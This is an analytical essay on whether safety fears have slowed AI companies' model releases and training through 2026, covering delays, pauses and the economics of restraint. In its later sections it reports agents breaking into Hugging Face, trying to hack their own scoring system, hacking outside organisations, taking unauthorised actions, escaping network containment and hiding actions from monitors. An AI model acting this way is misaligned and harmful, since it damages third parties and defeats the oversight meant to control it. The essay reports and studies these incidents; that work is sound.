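In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different sort of limit. Their "Scientist AI" has two main parts. One develops theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how likely each answer is to be true. The system has no goals of its own and takes no actions in the world. It could cover every field of science, so it is narrow only in what it does.

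Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. Companies that sell agents might pay for that. The danger of misuse would remain, because someone could still ask the system how to make a weapon. Someone could also turn it into an agent with a simple program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and then did it.

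Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, has pursued a related idea called Cognitive Emulation. Singh describes it as a design that limits what a system can do and makes it reason in ways that people can follow.

A company can focus on a narrower set of customers and build a stronger general model because those customers want one. In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, that an ordinary chatbot user might not care if a model's biochemistry improved from undergraduate to graduate level, but a drug company such as Pfizer would. He thought selling to businesses therefore gave Anthropic "a better incentive to develop the models as far as possible".

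### Building what you are afraid of

Several AI organisations exist because their founders worried about AI, so their early plans are a useful test of how fear affects spending. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. According to Big Technology, Elon Musk funded it partly because he feared Google could end up controlling AI.

OpenAI's safety researchers soon had their own reasons to want stronger models. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei, who led safety work there, wanted to train AI systems with human feedback. For that he needed a language model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully, so his team trained larger and larger ones. After GPT-2, which OpenAI had warned could be dangerous, he argued that the company should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. Big Technology reports that OpenAI then gave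 him 50 to 60 percent of its computing power to build GPT-3, a project a hundred times as large as GPT-2.

Donations were not going to pay for models of that size. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion the same year. The cap did little to restrain the search for revenue, since a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap took effect. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

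By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was citing safety as a reason to delay its stock-market listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that listing that year would be "ill-advised", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI rules out IPO this year*, which reposts a news report. The same report says that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, so the delay may not have changed much. In November Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* notes that California had sued OpenAI a week before, alleging that it had knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards. Pachocki had been calling for a slower pace since September, but by November the company also had a legal reason to look careful.

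Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic a few months later. According to Big Technology, they initially planned to build leading language models, adopt safe practices that would put pressure on other companies, and publish what they learned, except for the core technical details. TIME, which visited the company in 2024, quotes Amodei calling the dangers of AI "an empirical question". He argued that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems.

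Amodei has since made the argument more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are a "gold mine of insight", which is one reason he now wants more time to study them.

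This argument has some merit. In 2021, nobody could have watched hundreds of AI agents plan an attack together, because no model could do it then. But the argument has no natural stopping point, since researchers could always learn something new from the next model. It also supports studying strong models, which is different from selling them or being the first to build them. Outside evaluators can learn a lot from a model they didn't train, if the company that trained it gives them access.

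The case for selling products is mostly financial. On the podcast, Amodei said that a company with no revenue could not raise money or make deals for the next year's computing power. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. The company had hoped to stay below 150 employees until its chatbot took off in 2023. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an early Anthropic investor, told Big Technology that Amodei had promised to run a very small company, but that it was now "a very large company" and "a normal company".

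Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post by a critic of the company. Amodei had already admitted that the company struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure, as *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in February. As the claim predicts, Anthropic sought revenue from a focused group of customers, but it used the money to train stronger models.

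### Selling nothing

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wanted a company without customers. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying the company would be "fully insulated from the outside pressures" of running a large product.

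A company without customers does not have to release a model early to keep them, so it can spend an extra year on safety without losing sales. But in the Calder example, a company that gives customers zero weight uses all its chips for research, no matter how much it discounts research for risk. Fear can therefore lead a company to give up revenue without slowing its training.

SSI does not seem to be going slowly. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying it approaches safety and capabilities "in tandem", and SSI has said it wants to advance capabilities quickly while keeping safety ahead. In July 2026 the chip company Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. SSI has the narrowest possible product range, but it hopes to build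 something more general than anything now on sale.

SSI has shown that investors will fund research without revenue, at least up to a point. Singh, citing The Economist, puts its total reported funding at $8 billion. She adds that 29 new research companies founded over two years raised a combined $23 billion, though fewer than 35 percent of them had released a commercial product. Amodei was therefore too pessimistic about raising money without sales, but perhaps not by much, since SSI's $8 billion is only slightly more than the $7.3 billion Anthropic spent on computing capacity in 2025 alone.

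Investors can apply pressure too. A columnist at The Information wrote that anyone who gave money to SSI should think of it as a donation, because its founders seemed to have little interest in revenue or profit. Not every investor will see it that way, and Nvidia makes its money by selling the chips that SSI needs for training. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that SSI could be about to show its first product. If SSI sells a language model before it has built a safe superintelligence, it will have abandoned its original plan.

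Bengio avoided investors as well as customers. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, with about $30 million from donors to develop the Scientist AI. Nobody can push LawZero to release something early for profit. But at Patel's prices $30 million pays for only two or three megawatts of computing capacity, which is far too little to compete at the frontier. LawZero's effect on the danger therefore depends largely on whether bigger companies use what it builds.

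LawZero comes closest to fitting the claim about products, because fear led its founder to design a system to do less. It is much weaker evidence of how a frontier company would behave, since it had no frontier model development to slow down and no sales to lose.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders have always had to explain why people who fear AI should build more of it. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", which he describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as showing that careful practices are possible, then using competition to spread them. He does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. When people choose Anthropic over other companies because of a particular practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested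 in that practice.

Competitors have sometimes matched Anthropic's promises. After Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of ability without strong enough safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies, TIME reported. In 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI then made the same promise. But in a post about Amodei's second essay, thezvi wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in without giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect commercial secrets. He also worried that job candidates might praise a practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about why people go there.

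Critics say whatever Anthropic has done for safety, its founders helped to start the race. Hao describes how GPT-3, which Amodei's team built, persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into language models and drew the attention of researchers at Meta and in China. Some critics think few other companies would have tried anything so large at the time. But by Hao's own account, Google's leaders and Chinese investors did not commit fully until after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. A few months before that launch, Anthropic had decided to hold back its own chatbot for fear of setting off a race. So the criticism is stronger for the founders' years at OpenAI than for their first two years at Anthropic.

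Anthropic also became another competitor. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with μ at 1.5 and enmity (e) at 1, going from four teams to five lowers the safety level from 0.375 to 0.3. Enmity between the teams would have to fall by a fifth to offset that, and there has been little sign of such a fall between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders parted on bad terms. But the model leaves out the possibility that one team's good practices spread to the others, which Amodei's whole argument depends on.

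Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Thezvi replies that Anthropic is running two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety, and drawing other companies into both. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, so he considers this a bad trade-off. He also points to a footnote in which Amodei admits that a company can lead by example from second place, though with less effect.

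Leading makes AI less dangerous overall only if the extra influence it gives Anthropic reduces the danger by more than the extra speed increases it. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's case depends on his belief that careful companies can make the risk very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei was confident that the company would notice in time.

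Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has accused Amodei of almost the opposite, of believing that AI is "so scary that only they should do it". Amodei told Big Technology that this was "the most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. His denial fits the idea of a race to the top, which requires other companies to take part.

As evidence of his sincerity, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Thezvi agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it hasn't. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, but it had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches sees this as a sign that the company wasn't really making a sacrifice. But if the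 claim is right, a frightened company would also delay its next model and keep earning money from the ones it has.

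## Have safety fears delayed or restricted the release of models?

AI companies have held back models over safety since at least 2019. Outsiders can see a release delay more easily than a slower training run, because customers know what they can buy. A delay can be expensive, since a finished model earns nothing until customers pay to use it. But a delay affects what the company sells more than how fast it scales.

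### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but released only a version less than a tenth that size. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built and published their own copy, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

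The delay cost OpenAI very little money, because it did not start selling access to a language model until 2020. Tech Trenches describes the GPT-2 warning as the first of many that have been good publicity for the companies issuing them. A publicity motive is hard to rule out here, since OpenAI set up its capped-profit company a month after the announcement. Fake news and spam also fall far short of what OpenAI later defined as catastrophic risk.

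Anthropic had more to lose when it held back the first version of Claude in 2022. It trained the model that spring and kept it for safety research, fearing that a public chatbot would start a race and leave too little time to make later models safe. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. By one widely quoted estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, about a year after training it. Nobody knows whether Claude would have done as well as ChatGPT, but Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and had no other product to sell while it waited.

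OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. During those seven months, more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangers, including whether it would help people with weapons or hacking. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, and began charging $20 a month for a subscription. Some of the delay would have happened without any fear of catastrophe, because OpenAI was also training GPT-4 to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. Microsoft's Bing search engine was already using GPT-4 about five weeks before the official release.

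According to the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks and test results, OpenAI had also asked forecasters how the launch might affect racing between AI companies. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would reduce the danger, but OpenAI did not wait.

### Less time for testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for GPT-4. The newspaper attributed the shorter testing to competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

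OpenAI replied that automation had made safety testing faster. That is a reasonable explanation for existing tests, which a computer can run overnight. It is less reassuring about dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which people tend to find by using a model for a long time. If concern about catastrophe had determined the schedule, testing would probably have taken longer as the models became more capable.

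OpenAI made an exception that July, when Sam Altman postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and modify, saying it needed more safety tests. A company can add a filter to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later and kept selling its other models during the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview

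The 2026 cases began with a much more specific fear. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at breaking into software. According to AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a summary on a news aggregator, the model discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities, 99 percent of them still unfixed. When Anthropic asked it to write working attacks on Firefox, it succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for the previous model.

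Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. It announced the model in April and gave access to about 50 organisations, some of them through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose members included Google, Microsoft and Apple. The organisations could search their own software for weaknesses and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Such a delay is useful only until competitors have an equally capable model, and *Mythical monster*, an article written at the time, predicted that they would develop one sooner or later.

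In an October post on X, quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He did not estimate the lost sales, and he was defending his company's record in the same month it published its filing for investors. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic has sacrificed its "commercial lead" at such times, which seems the better description. Anthropic could still use Mythos itself, so the time it lost with customers did not necessarily set back its research.

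The restriction also cost Anthropic less than a complete ban on sales would have. Anthropic agreed to cover the first $100 million of Glasswing's costs, but *Mythical monster* reports that the company then planned to charge participants five times the price of Opus, its previous top model. Meanwhile, it kept selling Opus 4.6 and then Opus 4.7 to everyone else.

A shortage of chips may have contributed to the restrictions on Mythos. It sells for five times as much as Opus, so it probably needs far more computing power to run. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, from 4 March to 7 April, which would have saved computing power. If Anthropic was struggling to serve Opus, it could hardly have offered Mythos to the same number of people. But a shortage would not explain why it gave software makers access first, or why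 the restriction followed alarming test results. Safety fears were probably the reason for choosing who got Mythos, and the chip supply may have been part of the reason for limiting how many did.

Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos that its safety framework had not required the restriction. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement despite the restriction.

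### A public version, then a government shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It sold this model as Fable 5, with several classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists cybersecurity, biology research and distillation as the areas they covered. Distillation means training another model on Fable's answers, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to prevent competitors from doing that, whatever it thinks about catastrophe.

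Customers therefore got a restricted version of a general model, and at first they could not always tell when the restrictions applied, because Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests. It changed this practice within days after people complained. Some restrictions seem to have lasted. When OpenAI compared its new model with Fable 5.2 in November, it left out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model.

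Soon after the June launch, Fable went offline altogether, this time under pressure from the US government. On the seventh day of the shutdown, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *AI #173* that the Trump administration would let Fable return once Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a way of getting round its safeguards. He thought such a fix was impossible because a model that can write secure code has to understand how code fails. He argued that Anthropic therefore could not remove Fable's ability to attack software without also making it a worse programmer.

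We can learn almost nothing about Anthropic's own fear from the shutdown, because Anthropic had already decided that Fable was safe enough to sell. But the shutdown gave every AI company a new reason for caution. After it, a company that delayed a model with strong hacking abilities might have been worried about disaster, the government, or both.

### A model that stayed inside the company

By August Anthropic had a stronger model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used this model and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data.

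In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests several possible reasons why Anthropic kept Model 2 private. The company might have thought the model too dangerous to sell, or worried that releasing it would help other companies move faster. It might also have designed the model mainly for its own work. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz also notes that relatively few customers had adopted Fable 5, which would make launching a stronger model less attractive.

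We can't count Model 2 as a product that fear kept off the market unless we know which reason for withholding it mattered. Keeping it private protected the public from people who might have misused it. But the better the model was at research, the more it could speed up the development of its successors.

### OpenAI's three versions of Astra

In August, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous level in its framework. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began selling Astra, first to selected organisations, and allowed only a small group of testers to use the model's full hacking abilities.

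The delay was short for a model with such a serious rating, at less than four weeks from OpenAI's first public warning on 7 August. OpenAI's older models stayed on sale throughout. The government's action against Fable may also have had some influence.

In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model sometimes took actions it was not authorised to take. OpenAI could not expect to solve this by screening customers, because even a well-meaning customer might trigger the behaviour.

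At about the same time, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, so it seemed that a worried company had replaced a powerful product with a lesser one. The prices are consistent with that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* implies that GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). GPT-6.1 Sol cost a fifth as much.

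But OpenAI probably planned to release Sol anyway. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes it as an upgrade to an existing model and says that OpenAI launched it at DevDay, its developer conference. Companies don't usually organise a conference or prepare a model for sale in the few days after a bad test result. In November OpenAI released new versions of Astra and Sol together, which suggests that it treats them as a pair. An internal schedule from early September could still show that OpenAI brought Sol forward to fill the gap. On the present evidence, though, fear kept another product out of the October line-up but wasn't the reason OpenAI released Sol.

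OpenAI lost ground to competitors while it had no new Astra model. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some programming tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra on an overall index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and was cheaper at launch. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's position, though the company might have fallen behind even with that model on sale.

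OpenAI's most recent major release, on 17 November, was GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. If the new Astra replaced the shelved one, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. The new model cost 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra. Individual subscribers and businesses could use it from the first day, while GPT-6 Astra had gone to selected organisations first.

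*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers again found strong hacking abilities and that the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. This time OpenAI relied on filters. *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that the company added extra filters for certain cybersecurity requests and was expanding Daybreak, a programme that lets approved security specialists work with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had limited a Critical-rated model to a few organisations two and a half months earlier, but it now sold one to anyone with a $20 subscription and blocked the requests it considered risky.

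The cheaper model had also caught up. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, which had been OpenAI's best model in September. So even if a company does turn to a lesser product out of fear, the product may not stay lesser for long. (The index measures general ability, and a model can match another's score without being as good at hacking.)

### Anthropic's November pause

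On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. He said this was because the company's misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

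Anthropic separately postponed the pretraining of its next model, and some reports confused the two decisions. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to the model whose training Anthropic had delayed. That model had not started training, so it can't be the one waiting for better classifiers. Scripps News treats the decisions separately and notes that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months.

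Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, which looks inconsistent with the pause. It may have decided only after releasing them that its classifiers were too weak for later models. Or it may have paused earlier but exempted the two because it regarded them as updates to models already on sale. Amodei's wording fits either explanation. He wrote of pushing back "some model launches", which doesn't rule out others, and he didn't say when the pause began.

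In both cases Anthropic judged its safeguards adequate for the 5.2 models but inadequate for something stronger. This is coherent, and roughly what a company would do if its fear rose with the ability of its models. It also suited a company about to list its shares, because it let Anthropic launch its products before the listing and announce its restraint afterwards.

Amodei called the delays "costly" but gave no figures, and the cost may have been fairly low. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in Mynavi's report, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, so Anthropic already sold the highest-scoring model while it was holding back stronger ones. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's existing models also stayed on sale during the training delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading company has a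 reason to wait, and Anthropic seems to have been in the lead when it waited.

The public can't tell when a company first planned to launch a model it has never named. Johnson reports that the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic are from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and they may know which launches it postponed and by how long. Until one of them publishes those details, the pause is weaker evidence than the hold on Mythos, because in that case the public knew which model Anthropic was restricting and who could use it.

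### From a feared race to measured dangers

| Model | Main stated fear | Time held back | On sale meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news and spam | 9 months for the full version | No language models |
| First Claude | Starting a race | About a year | Nothing |
| GPT-4 | Several kinds of misuse | 7 months | GPT-3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking | About 4 months | Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |
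| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Under 4 weeks after the first public warning | Older OpenAI models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Acting without permission | Never released | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Newer Anthropic models | Misuse | No end date as of 30 November | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |

In 2019 OpenAI was guessing how people might use GPT-2, and in 2022 Anthropic was guessing how competitors would react to Claude. But the companies that withheld models in 2026 mostly had test results showing that a model could break into software or had gone beyond its instructions. None of them is known to have withheld a model mainly because releasing it would speed up the AI race, although that may have been one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Model 2 private.

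A specific danger is easier to act on than a general fear of catastrophe, because testers can measure it and engineers can work on it. The company can end the delay and sell the model once a classifier catches enough of the hacking requests, even if the model's makers are as worried as ever about where AI is heading. This helps explain how companies could keep releasing stronger models while warning of disaster.

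A company's other products matter as much as its fears when it delays a model. Since 2023, every company that held back a model has had other good models to sell, so the delay cost it much less in lost sales than Anthropic's delay did in 2022. When a company with a popular product postpones the next one for a month or two, that is weak evidence of fear. The delay of the first Claude is better evidence than most of the later cases, even though Anthropic had no hacking scores to point to, because the company gave up its only possible source of sales.

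Filters work best against misuse, where the danger comes from a customer's request. They are less useful when the model itself misbehaves, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in testing. The company may then have to retrain or abandon the model, which costs far more than adding a classifier. GPT-6.1 Astra is only one example, but if misbehaviour becomes a more common problem than misuse, companies may find it harder to keep their delays so short.

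## Have safety fears slowed the training of new models?

Pausing training is closer to what the claim predicts than withholding a finished model from customers, because it delays the creation of a stronger model. OpenAI slowed work on Astra on 7 August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking fears. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each held up some training more than once, for periods ranging from eleven days to at least six weeks.

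### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face noticed an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The agents also tried to hack the system that scored their performance.

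In his September essay, Amodei argued that the damage was small mostly because the agents were not yet very capable. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, enough to count as catastrophic under OpenAI's framework. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

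The break-in also showed that a model could do harm before anyone released it, so OpenAI had to change how it trained and tested its models.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way of running code. It then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could resume.

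OpenAI also halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. RL training was the obvious thing to stop because a model in RL training may be writing code and using tools on real computer networks, whereas a model in pretraining only learns from data. OpenAI spent the two weeks hardening its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses, and extending its monitoring.

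Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two weeks ended. It first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check that its safeguards worked, and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended and responds to human oversight. The announcement did not give a score that a model had to reach. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it started the run on 28 August.

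Astra had to meet extra conditions. Many research jobs that used it stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to better-isolated systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

A company whose agents had just broken into someone else's computers would secure its own systems even if it had no fear of catastrophe, because another break-in could bring lawsuits. That motive explains the two-week halt fairly well. It explains the hold on the largest run much less well, because a company that only wanted to fix insecure systems would not need more evidence of alignment. OpenAI did not say when it had planned to start that run, so outsiders cannot work out how much time it lost. If the break-in caused the hold, the hold lasted about six weeks at most.

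On 20 September, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its new containment rules, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped more work than it had before. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the Press Trust of India quoted the company as saying it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

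That pause ended on 1 October, after eleven days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI first set teams of agents to break out of its restricted systems, and that they succeeded. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between machines, reached the live internet and communicated with each other across barriers. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents.

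OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a modest standard, since routes could still exist that are hard to exploit or that monitors would notice. But the company also barred internet access when it resumed training.

OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and OpenAI itself made the decision that it was safe to continue.

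Together, the two halts stopped some of OpenAI's most important RL training for 25 of the 72 days between 21 July and 1 October, a serious interruption for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Anthropic pauses some training and postpones more

At the end of July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, the company said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a mock company network, where a model practises tasks and is scored. Anthropic also halted hacking tests run by outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second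 of the leading AI companies to reveal a temporary pause in some of its training.

Anthropic stopped only the exercises it considered riskiest, while OpenAI stopped all RL training on the models it was preparing for release.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay.

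Anthropic is using the time mainly to make its model weights harder to steal and to improve the next model's alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters, is improving its pretraining data and RL environments, and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

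Anthropic will wait longer to start training if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is the only published condition for starting, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has been met.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, customer products | 2 weeks |
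| OpenAI, largest RL run | The planned run | The same | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Sales of existing models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk RL environments | Other training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Start of pretraining for the next model | Research, sales of existing models | At least 6 weeks |

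Fear of catastrophe is a more convincing explanation for the part of Anthropic's delay spent on alignment than for the part spent on security. A thief who copied a model's weights could use them for an attack with no safeguards, but could also sell them to a competitor, and any company would want to protect an asset that cost billions of dollars to develop. A commercial motive explains less about the alignment work, although customers do like models that follow instructions.

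### How long is six weeks?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, giving up six weeks would halve its lead.

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate a much smaller delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). They estimate that dangerous abilities would arrive a median of only two or three days later, though they think their model understates the effect a little.

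Both assessments could be right, because they measure different things. The next Claude might well come out six weeks late, but later generations may hardly be late at all, because Anthropic's researchers are still working and the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November. The forecast of two or three days also assumes that AI will soon do much of the research itself, so anyone who doubts that has reason to trust the estimate less.

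### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next one

Anthropic also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees the rule as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

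Research doesn't stop during the wait, because people can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work k times as fast, and they have to wait w days for it. In that time they get through what would have taken w/k days with the new model, so the rule costs them

w × (1 − 1/k) days

If a model speeds up research by 20 percent, k is 1.2 and a 14-day wait sets research back by a little over two days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets it back by seven days, and a 75-day wait by more than five weeks. The setback recurs with each new model and grows as models become more useful to researchers.

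Lifland's group likes the idea for this reason. It predicts that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research, would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. It predicts that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. So the 14-day wait, which got less attention, might slow AI more than the six-week delay that made headlines.

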